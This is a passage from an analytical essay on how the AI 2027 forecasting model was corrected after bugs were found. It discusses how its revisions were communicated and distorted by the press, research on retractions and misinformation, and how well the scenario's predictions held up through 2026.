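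This is manageable even for a revision with five changes. They can be made in 120 orders, but there are only 32 combinations of changes to test, so the forecaster needs 32 runs of the model. Using the same random draws in every run keeps simulation noise from hiding the smaller effects. A quicker method is to test each change alone and report how much of the total shift the separate effects leave unexplained. In the example, correcting the speed alone adds 18 months, correcting the gap alone adds 10, and the other 6 appear only when both are corrected.

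The AI Futures Project published a partial split when it replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. With Lifland's middle values and superexponential growth, the date for the superhuman coder moved about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Sorted by cause, the project's figures look like this:

| Change | Approximate delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Updated parameters | 1 year | New data (0.6 years), the rest mostly new estimates |
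| Smaller research speed-up from early AI | 2 years | A bug, an overlooked assumption and a new modelling choice |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New projections |
| Computing power needed for experiments | 1 year | New modelling choice |

This is much more informative than a single number, but the largest row, at two years, still combines different causes. The old model gave AI too large a speed-up on the way to the superhuman coder, and the project attributed half of that difference to the bug and half to a more optimistic choice of method. The same two years also include the effect of diminishing returns, which the authors had left out without realising it. The bug therefore explains at most about one year of the five. Mistakes account for more of the old date if readers also count the overlooked assumption, which was closer to an error than to a choice.

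### When the target changes

A change of definition can hide part of a revision. The Automated Coder, for example, is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. With Lifland's parameters, the old time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. The new model gave 2032 for the same milestone, about five years later, and late 2030 for the Automated Coder. A reader who compares the old date for the superhuman coder with the new date for the Automated Coder sees a delay of only a little over three years and misses well over a year of the revision.

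The solution is to run the new model once for the old target, as the AI Futures Project did in December. Readers can then separate the effect of the revision from that of the change of target. Similarly, under Practice 7.5 of the UK code, when a change of method affects official statistics, their producers should give advance notice, explain the extent of the change and, where possible, recalculate past figures so that the whole series is comparable.

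The conditions attached to a forecast are part of its target too. In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters decided that their dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing slows AI down, but only 10% if governments intervene, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. The overall probability is

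$$0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 10\%=42\%$$

If the forecaster changes a published figure from 42% to 50%, readers will probably think AI is ahead of schedule, though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

The real case is harder because the forecasters hadn't all made the same assumption about slowdowns, and nobody can convert their earlier forecasts to the new basis without knowing what each person assumed. The team then edited the supplementary materials to match its decision, so anyone interpreting an older forecast also needs the previous wording. A notice for this kind of change should state the old and new conditions and give the forecast under both, or say that the forecaster can't reconstruct the old one.

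### Paying critics and asking them first

A team can only disclose the errors it knows about, and forecasters have little reason to keep checking finished work. An error bounty gives other people a reason to look. It also shows that the team wants to hear about mistakes, which may matter more than the money. A critic who needs 40 hours to understand a model and has an even chance of finding an error worth $100 would earn an expected $1.25 an hour. Even titotal's $500 award was probably poor pay for rebuilding the AI 2027 model's equations, so bounties of this size mostly reward people who would have looked anyway.

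Bounties work better with a few rules. The team should say in advance what counts as an error, because otherwise critics and authors will argue about whether a doubtful assumption qualifies. It should also set a deadline for replying to reports and publish every report it accepts, naming the finder if they agree. Someone outside the team could decide disputed claims. Paying more for errors that change the headline forecast would encourage critics to test the model instead of looking for typos, although the team may need time to work out which errors change it.

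Advance review can catch some errors before they require a correction notice, especially if reviewers run the code as well as read the text. A reviewer could start the simulation a few years in the past and check whether it reaches today's level of AI. This test would have exposed the speed-up bug. Reviewers can also comment on the presentation. A member of the AI Futures Project asked online readers for feedback on a later scenario's name as well as its content.

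NISO recommends (section 3) that publishers make reasonable efforts to show a retraction notice to the article's authors before publishing it. Forecasters write their own notices, so they should show a draft to the critic who found the error. The critic can check that the team has understood the complaint and hasn't conceded a weaker version of it. The critic shouldn't have a veto, because a stubborn one could delay the correction indefinitely. If the critic still disagrees after a week or so, the team can publish the notice with a link to the critic's objection.

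### What a small team can afford

All this takes time that a team could spend on a better forecast. DHSC, the UK's health department, reserves the right not to publish some minor revisions if the resources required would outweigh the benefit to users. Insee notes that corrections also create work for users, who may have to load the new data and redo their analysis, so it tries to limit how often it reissues figures. People who build their own forecasts on somebody else's model face the same extra work. A group that already publishes quarterly updates can save minor changes for the next one and fix major errors immediately.

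The basic notice takes little extra work, because the team needs most of the information to fix the error anyway. Splitting a revision takes more, mainly because someone must be able to switch each change on and off. The programmer can easily add the switches while making the changes, but separating the changes months later is tedious.

Openness can also hurt a team's reputation. A forecaster with a long list of corrections may look less careful than one who publishes no code and admits no errors, even if the second one's model has more of them. Stating how much each correction changed the forecast helps, because readers can see that most changed it very little. A team that is short of time can publish the basic notice first and add the split later, with its own date, as long as it doesn't attribute the whole shift to new evidence in the meantime.

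## Do corrections reach the people who relied on the forecast?

Even a complete correction notice helps only the people who see it. The AI Futures Project put its corrections in the timelines supplement and on its blog, but AI 2027 had reached far more people through interviews, videos and news reports. Many of them probably first learned from newspapers in January 2026 that the dates had changed. The newspaper reports exaggerated the change and included little about its causes.

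### How the delay grew in the telling

The Guardian reported, in an article the Irish Examiner republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the team published. But its comparison of the dates did not account for either point.

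The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared its old mode with the new model's output. They had also presented a date calculated from Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view. It accused the Guardian, the Mirror and the business magazine Inc. of implying that it had been confident about 2027. The choice of numbers made a large difference to the apparent delay:

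| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with the new model's Automated Coder date, on Lifland's parameters | 2027 | May 2031 | About 4 years |
| Old mode with Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder | 2027 | Late 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, both times | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |

Only the last row compares the same statistic for the same person and milestone.

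Within weeks of publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project had explained the difference between its mode and median forecasts in a roundup of reactions. Its example was a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of slowing AI down. Each is unlikely, so the most likely story leaves them all out. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one slows AI down is $1-0.7^3$, or 66%, which makes the median later than the story. The new model's website also stated that its default dates used Lifland's parameters. Journalists could therefore have avoided these mistakes, although the old medians were hard to find.

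Other outlets exaggerated the change. Inc. reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold the Guardian's report in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* and changed "mid-2030" to the middle of the 2030s. A similar slip moved the melting of the glaciers from 2350 to 2035.

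Some articles also misreported the reasons for the change. The Guardian had quoted a risk expert, Malcolm Murray, who said that many other people were pushing their timelines back as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. Bug's Croatian retelling, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, gave this as the main reason for Kokotajlo's own revision. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki) wrote that the revision was more than the correction of a miscalculation, and attributed it to power shortages, slow data center construction and limited chip supplies. Slower growth in computing power did contribute, but less than better modelling of how AI speeds up research. Readers of these articles would have concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than expected, although the revision mainly showed that the old model was poor.

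The project responded by changing the website's default settings and publishing a table with separate columns for the mode, the median and the model's output at median parameters. This fixed the presentation for later visitors, but it didn't keep the press up to date. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) still reported that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, although they moved their forecasts to earlier dates that same month.

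### "Officially postponed"

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called AI 2027 a work of fiction when it came out. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that his estimate was now around 2030. Marcus treated this as a concession in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that American policy had been built around an idea "never grounded in a sound analysis of AI", and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been sold that idea.

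The revision is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years, and a forecaster with a median of 2030 still sees a substantial chance of AGI in 2027 or 2028. Marcus went further and declared that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's new estimate doesn't justify that certainty. Marcus could have made a better case by citing the bug in the research speed-up, which was a fault in the analysis itself.

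His reading was also soon out of date. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were announcing that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". A month earlier, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers, the general public and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. The April 2025 model was still flawed, but a single revision is little evidence of who will turn out to be right.

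### Millions of views and a few hundred likes

The original had a very large audience for a forecast with technical supplements. Its website had almost one million early visitors, and the authors counted 166,000 viewers of one podcast interview. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. By December 2025, a video about it by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or a little over nine minutes per view.

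Judging by public figures, the revisions seem to have had a much smaller direct audience than the video. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update had 165 likes in a saved copy of the page, and the November update had 209. The video had 363,413. People use the like button differently on blogs and on YouTube, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But even if only one blog reader in a hundred clicked it, the November update would have had about 21,000 readers, or one for every 425 views of the video.

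Those posts announced new dates, which are more newsworthy than corrections. The notes about bugs probably had even fewer readers. The authors' first public admission about the superexponential curve was especially easy to miss because it came near the end of the same roundup of reactions. They conceded there that they had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" and promised to make its influence clearer.

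Newspapers carried the revision to a wide public. Forecasters therefore face a difficult choice between a precise notice that few people read and distorted press coverage that many people read. The best defence is probably to open the announcement with a like-for-like comparison of the old and revised forecasts, which a journalist in a hurry can copy.

### What happens to retracted papers

Even in scientific publishing, where journals mark retracted papers and databases index the notices, later citations rarely acknowledge a retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They searched the full text of openly available articles for passages that cited these papers after the year of retraction. Of the 13,252 passages they found, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

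*Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) classified 238 documents that cited retracted articles. The great majority cited them approvingly, even where the journal had retracted the article for fabricated data. Researchers can have good reasons to cite a retracted paper, for instance as an example of bad science, but this is less common.

Retraction reduces how often researchers cite a paper. *Self-correction in science* compared retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted, and found that retraction cut citations to less than half, leaving about two a year. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* is a systematic review of papers on a type of molecule that may help diagnose disease. It found that researchers had cited 621 of 792 papers again after retraction, and had cited 238 of them more often than before. These increases don't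 show that retraction has no effect, because a journal may retract a paper a few months after publishing it, when hardly anyone has had time to cite it.

News of a retraction spreads further when the paper is famous. Hsiao and Schneider's summary of earlier research includes Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, which linked the MMR vaccine to autism. From 2005 to 2010, when the paper was only partly retracted, 38% of citations mentioned the retraction. From 2011 to 2018, after the full retraction, 72% did. For two notorious COVID-19 papers, 47.5% of citations mentioned the retraction. AI 2027 is famous enough that its revision made the news, so the correction may reach more of its readers than it would for an obscure forecast with the same bug.

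Indirect use is harder to stop. One of the studies in the same summary looked at 161 articles that cited papers citing a single retracted paper. It found that 23 of them relied on the retracted information without citing the original. A notice on the original can't reach the readers of those 23 articles. This problem is probably worse for forecasts, since most people who use one in a business plan or a decision about their savings don't list their sources. Nobody has measured it, so this is an inference from how people use forecasts.

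### Why a correction may not change what people believe

Even people who read a correction may keep relying on the information it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, 1994) describes an experiment in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire, many people still blamed the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. They did this less when the messages also gave another cause, such as arson.

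Warning people that misinformation can keep influencing them after it is corrected also helps. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010), in *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, told some people in advance exactly how this happens, and those people relied less on the misinformation. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts helped less. Combining the specific warning with an alternative explanation worked best, but the misinformation still had some influence.

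Misinformation can still influence people after it is corrected, but the remaining effect is often small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections removed most of the misinformation's effect, leaving a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse when that source was credible, people had heard the claim several times, or the correction came late.

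If these results apply to forecasts, it helped that AI 2027's own authors issued the corrections. But the corrections would have been less effective because many readers trusted the authors, the 2027 date was in the title and widely repeated, and the note about the speed-up bug came eight months after publication. The experiments also suggest that if a notice withdraws a date without offering another, readers may keep relying on the old one. A notice is more likely to work if it replaces August 2027 with November 2029 and explains how the bug produced the earlier date.

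This research is hard to apply to forecasts, however. A closet either contained paint or didn't, while the repaired AI 2027 model still gave a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone who still takes 2027 seriously after reading the correction may have understood it. To test whether the error still affects readers, researchers could tell one group about the 55% forecast and then correct it to 30%, and tell another group only about the 30%. If the first group ended up with higher estimates, the difference would be the continued influence of the error.

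### Does admitting an error damage a reputation?

The best evidence comes from scientists' citations. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined citations to the earlier work of authors who had a single retracted paper. The sample covered 667 retractions, 1,737 authors and 45,039 earlier papers, none of them retracted. The study matched each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had nearly the same citation history, then compared their citations after the retraction.

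| | Authors reported the error | Someone else did |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper, five or more years later | −86.2% | −81.5% |
| Authors' earlier papers, first two years | No significant loss | −4.7% |
| Authors' earlier papers, five or more years later | No significant loss | −12.5% |

A retraction hurts the retracted paper either way, but it hurts the authors' other work only when somebody else reports the problem. Lu and colleagues suggest that scientists may be rewarding honesty, but also that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, in which case reporting them isn't what protects the authors' other work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Authors reported their own errors in only 22% of retractions, so the estimate for self-reported errors is also less precise.

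Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017) similarly found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after a retraction. Eminent scientists lost more than others did when the cause was fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of this difference after an honest mistake.

Scientists may also fear the damage more than they should. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 scientists about hypothetical findings that other researchers had failed to reproduce. They overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt a researcher's reputation, and they thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. Because the cases were hypothetical, these opinions are weaker evidence than actual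 citation losses.

### Why silence can still pay

None of this guarantees that honesty pays. Suppose that a researcher finds a serious error in their own paper that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it costs them $P$ citations a year on that paper. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone else exposes the error, which has probability $q$. In that case they lose $P$ and also $S$ citations a year across their earlier work. Reporting the error is cheaper if

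$$q(P+S)>P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\frac{P}{P+S}$$

Lu and colleagues estimate that a retracted paper loses an average of 2.88 citations a year, and that an author's earlier papers together lose another 2.36 when someone else reported the error. A researcher who cared only about citations would therefore stay silent if the chance of exposure was below 55%, even if confessing brought no additional penalty.

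The real chance of correction is probably lower in most fields. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an article by an editor, cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for criticising published research. Only 21.5% were ever corrected. Some of the reports were presumably mistaken, but errors that nobody has reported are probably corrected even less often.

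Forecasters have even less reason to admit errors. No editor can force them to retract, and a forecaster who publishes no code is unlikely to be caught. The protection scientists seem to get for reporting their own mistakes may not extend to forecasters, because it depends on colleagues who read the notice and understand the reason. Forecasters also answer to journalists and politicians, who may see only that the date has moved. The AI Futures Project published its code, paid its critics and announced its new dates, and newspapers presented it in headlines as having backed down from a prophecy. They would have had nothing to report about a forecaster who quietly stopped mentioning an equally bad estimate. One episode can't show how often this happens, but other forecasters will have noticed it.

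Regular updates may help, because a revision every three months is less dramatic than a single large reversal. It may also help if more people score forecasts whose authors have gone quiet, as Todd did. Public bets address silence more directly, because forecasters win or lose money whether or not they mention the forecast again. Soon after AI 2027 came out, its authors bet $100 at even odds that AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with an outsider as judge.

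## How far should a conclusion be trusted after a sub-model fails?

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. When an argument fails, a reader's confidence in its conclusion should therefore return to what it would have been without the argument. It should fall further only if the failure is evidence against the conclusion. For example, if capable people searched hard for a reason to expect superhuman coders in 2027 and found only a flawed one, that is mild evidence that no good reason exists.

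It is hard to work out how confident the reader would have been otherwise, because forecasters mix a model's output with their own judgement. Three tests help:

- Rerun the forecast with the faulty part fixed, and again with it removed.
- Ask what the forecasters would have published if that part had given a different answer.
- Check whether the remaining support is independent of the part that failed.

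### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 50% chance that some milestone arrives by a certain year, and everything else the forecaster knows suggests 20%. The forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.6, so the published forecast is

$$0.6\times 50\%+0.4\times 20\%=38\%$$

A critic then finds a bug. The repaired model gives 25%, and the forecaster cuts its weight to 0.4, since a program with one serious bug may well have others. The new forecast is

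$$0.4\times 25\%+0.6\times 20\%=22\%$$

Most of the fall comes from the model's new output. With the old weight of 0.6, the forecast would have been 23%. The weight would matter more if the repaired model's output were still far from the estimate based on the other evidence. If that output were 45%, for instance, the forecast would be 35% with the old weight and 30% with the new one.

This calculation assumes that the model had no influence on the 20%. Suppose instead that the forecaster would have said 12% before seeing the model, and that its 50% pulled this up to 20%. That is 8 of the 38 points between them, or 21% of the way. The model's real weight in the first forecast was therefore

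$$0.6+0.4\times 0.21\approx 0.68$$

After the repair, the model gives 25% instead of 50%, so the same pull would raise the 12% only to about 15%, and the new forecast would be 19%. If the forecaster ignores the pull, the new forecast is 17%. A forecaster who fixes the model but leaves the other grounds at 20% therefore keeps three to five points of the original error. Few people can tell what they would have thought without a model they have worked on for months, so it helps to write down an estimate before running the model.

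### Rerunning AI 2027 without the disputed parts

The full repairs cut the time-horizon method's estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Removing parts of the method shows what the forecast date depended on. The dates below come from a rough calculation with the April 2025 model's middle values. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns to research, which would make the dates in the first two rows later.

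| | Superexponential growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up as published | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| Research speed-up with the bug fixed | mid 2027 | mid 2029 |
| No research speed-up | autumn 2028 | autumn 2031 |

With middle values, arrival by the end of 2027 requires both superexponential growth and a research speed-up. Fixing the bug alone doesn't push the date past 2027.

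Even without superexponential growth, some runs of the full simulation still produce a superhuman coder early, because in those runs AI needs a much shorter time horizon or each doubling takes less time. Lifland's June 2025 figure for this case was over a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and fixing the speed-up bug would lower it. For a reader who agrees with titotal about the growth curve, this model therefore makes a superhuman coder by 2027 unlikely but possible, which could still justify modest precautions.

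### Did the story depend on the model?

In the online discussion of titotal's critique, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that hardly any of AI 2027's authors had got their beliefs from the timelines model. He compared it to a rough estimate made partway through a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. He thought people who forecast something this complicated use a mental picture that covers far more than a formal model can, and he wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better without its supplements. Another commenter replied that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story.

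Kokotajlo then talked to Lifland and tried to reconstruct what had happened. He thought Habryka's description was somewhat accurate but undersold the research. He rejected the stronger claim that the supplements had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. The team had written the story and the supplements in parallel, editing both for months. As Kokotajlo remembered it, each supplement had a different influence:

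| Supplement | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The authors copied its results directly into the story |
| AI goals | An early version determined what the AIs ultimately want |
| Security | The authors used it to confirm that a theft of the AI was likely, and to plan the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | The authors took their milestones and the size of the research speed-ups from it, and otherwise used it as a check |
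| Timelines | A crude early version contributed to the choice of 2027, and the final version was a check |

This account mostly supports Habryka about the timelines supplement, but not about the other supplements. The bug in the published timelines program can't have caused the original choice of 2027, because the authors made that choice first. An error in the compute forecast, however, would have directly affected the plot.

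Judging by this account, a correct program would most likely have led to the same story with the same title. When the finished model helped move Kokotajlo's median to 2028, the team kept the story's dates, partly because a one-year delay would hardly have changed the implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the model had led them to think 2027 wasn't plausible. A 30% chance probably wouldn't have done that.

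If the authors would have kept 2027 whether the model gave it 55% or 30%, the story is robust to the bug, but a reader can't treat the 55% as the reason for the date. The model still gave the date limited support, because it could have ruled 2027 out and didn't.

The independence test is harder for AI 2027 to pass. The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's front page that it based the scenario on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Wargames can help explore what people might do with powerful AI, but they provide little evidence about when it will arrive. The trend extrapolations overlap with the model, and so does Lifland's and Kokotajlo's judgement, because the modelling had changed both of their timelines.

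One commenter suggested that METR's time horizons gave separate support, because anybody can extend that trend without using the authors' intuitions. Habryka replied that the trend had few data points and that METR's tasks were well specified, with tests for a correct answer more or less already written. He argued that horizons for writing, graphic design or forecasting would give drastically different curves. Getting from a year-long horizon on METR's tasks to automated AI research therefore requires many further assumptions, which come from the same view of AI that the trend is supposed to check.

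### A model that could have given any answer

A repaired model may still deserve little weight if its authors could have made it produce almost any date. The same commenter argued that forecasters who choose a sensitive function and then pick parameters that feel right "might as well draw the graph by hand". On this view, fixing the code makes the calculation more accurate, but the result still depends on the forecasters' intuitions.

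Probability theory supports the objection. The effect of a result on a reader's odds depends on how much more likely that result was if the claim is true:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result if true})}{P(\text{result if false})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive early, which is odds of one to four. A fairly rigid model would give an early date 90% of the time if AI will arrive early and 30% of the time if it won't. An early date from that model multiplies the reader's odds by three, which raises the estimate to 43%. If forecasters can adjust a model until it looks reasonable to them, the two figures might be 90% and 80%, and the same early date would raise the estimate only to 22%. Repairing a bug can change the date a model gives without making the model less flexible.

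Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had tried not to tune them to fit his existing beliefs, but assumed he had done so to some extent. In practice, though, the AI 2027 model wasn't infinitely flexible. The repairs moved its median to November 2029, and the authors published that date although they could have adjusted a few guesses to get 2027 back. The model is best treated as an orderly record of what its authors believed about each step. It deserves about as much weight as their judgement on those steps, plus a little for showing that the steps fit together.

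### Grading the scenario

Events provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of parameters. In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved compared with the story in AI 2027. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI's was $500 billion in October. The rise took about two months in the story and six in reality, a third of the predicted pace. The first three rows below come from that grading, and the last comes from Todd's comparison of forecasts in October 2026.

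| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% figure depended on how they averaged the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the lower figures were the better guide. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped some old predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid 2025, so faster progress doesn't fully explain the increase.

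If reality moves at a pace $p$ relative to the story, an event that comes $T$ months after publication in the story should come after $T/p$ months. In the story, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, after 21 months, and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, after about 33. At 90% of the story's pace, these would happen in March 2027 and spring 2028. At 70%, they would happen in October 2027 and March 2029. The formula assumes that the pace stays constant, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for this delayed their start date for the takeoff from late 2027 to mid 2028.

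The written parts of the story were reasonably accurate about 2025. Its coding agents, which worked more like employees but were unreliable, resembled the real ones. The August review was less favourable about mid-2026, when the story has China concentrating its AI research in one national effort, because the reviewers saw no sign of that. They also found that American AI companies' security was probably worse than in the story. The largest numerical error was about how much the public would worry about AI.

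*Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's post on LessWrong, called the predictions for mid 2025 "substantially vindicated" because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. The post described this as a delay of about one month. But AI 2027 came out in April, so events that should have taken five months took six, which is 83% of the predicted pace.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, lists many parallels between the AI 2027 story and real events. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and its company keeps a later model from the public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws, to only about 40 organisations. FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many of the story's details were right. This is a serious limitation, because a story with hundreds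 of details will match some events by chance. Because of the parallels, FutureSearch's forecaster moved the date for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch had also supplied forecasts for the original timelines supplement, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

Todd called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he compared. But he took the 70% to 90% figure from the AI Futures Project, so his revenue comparison is the main independent evidence he adds.

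Fair grading also needs a baseline, since a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting what everyone else predicted. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project, published one from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the coding test at the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%, so many respondents overestimated it, as AI 2027 did. Their median for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. AI 2027 most clearly did better than the survey on revenue, where its forecast for OpenAI alone was much closer, although it was published a few months later and had the benefit of newer information.

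### Which results test the timelines model?

AI 2027's forecasts of revenue and company valuations didn't come from its timelines model, so their success isn't evidence for that model. Two other results are directly relevant to it.

In the February grading, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April model that matched the story's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the publicised curve, which contained the plotting error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right to give both figures. Readers who had followed the public graph needed the second to learn that it had been much too fast, and without the first, the plotting error would have counted against a model that had done well.

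The first result still can't settle the argument about superexponential growth. Before any research speed-up, a 15-minute horizon grows in a year to about 1.9 hours on the model's superexponential path and 1.6 hours on its exponential path. That gap is far smaller than METR's usual error, which is a factor of two in either direction. After two years, the horizons are 38 hours and 10 hours, so the test only becomes informative in 2027.

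The other result is for the research speed-up, the part of the model that had the bug. It received one of the scenario's worst grades in February, at about 17% of what the authors had predicted. One author commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that this was arguably too harsh, because they had published before METR found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and so their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. If the author is right, the worst error was in the starting value, and the grade is weaker evidence about how fast the speed-up was growing. In either case, the overall pace of 65% obscured a very poor result for the part of the model that critics had attacked.

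### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The evidence about research speed-ups changed sharply in November 2026, when four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that, judging by well-specified tests, AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of the company's co-founders said could have helped competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

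METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, their replacement model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the fastest of the group's.

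So the better-tested model may have failed where the faulty model's account looked good. Other forecasters were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself).

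Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This method is sound if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were wrong. But if the structure is wrong, the few surviving runs may match the evidence by accident, and their predictions deserve little trust. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. They listed possible reasons for the model's failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

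They also extended several trends without using the full model, and most of these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the model that failed. But the trends are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, including its staff's estimates of how AI affects their productivity, so a mistake in those sources would affect several methods at once.

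Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such a mistake is likely. He had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. METR didn't rule out that Anthropic had greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which would make sense if its researchers had become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

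Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of their own productivity gains, which reached 12 times in one informal poll. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the staff or 30% of the computing power to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. From this, he calculates a gain of about 1.3 times for individual researchers and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not much higher.

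Another critique is about what time horizons measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares them with data from real research work inside AI companies. In that work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks. The essay calculates that the original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high for such work. A 100-fold gap is a little under seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the April model's rate. But according to the essay, the real horizons at OpenAI are growing much more slowly than the forecast curve.

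It would be unfair to grade the curve only on office tasks, because it was a forecast of METR's measure and its authors had warned that real work could be harder. But the forecast depended on a link between benchmark horizons and real coding jobs, and the essay is evidence that this link is weak, even where the horizon trend itself did well.

### Right for the wrong reasons

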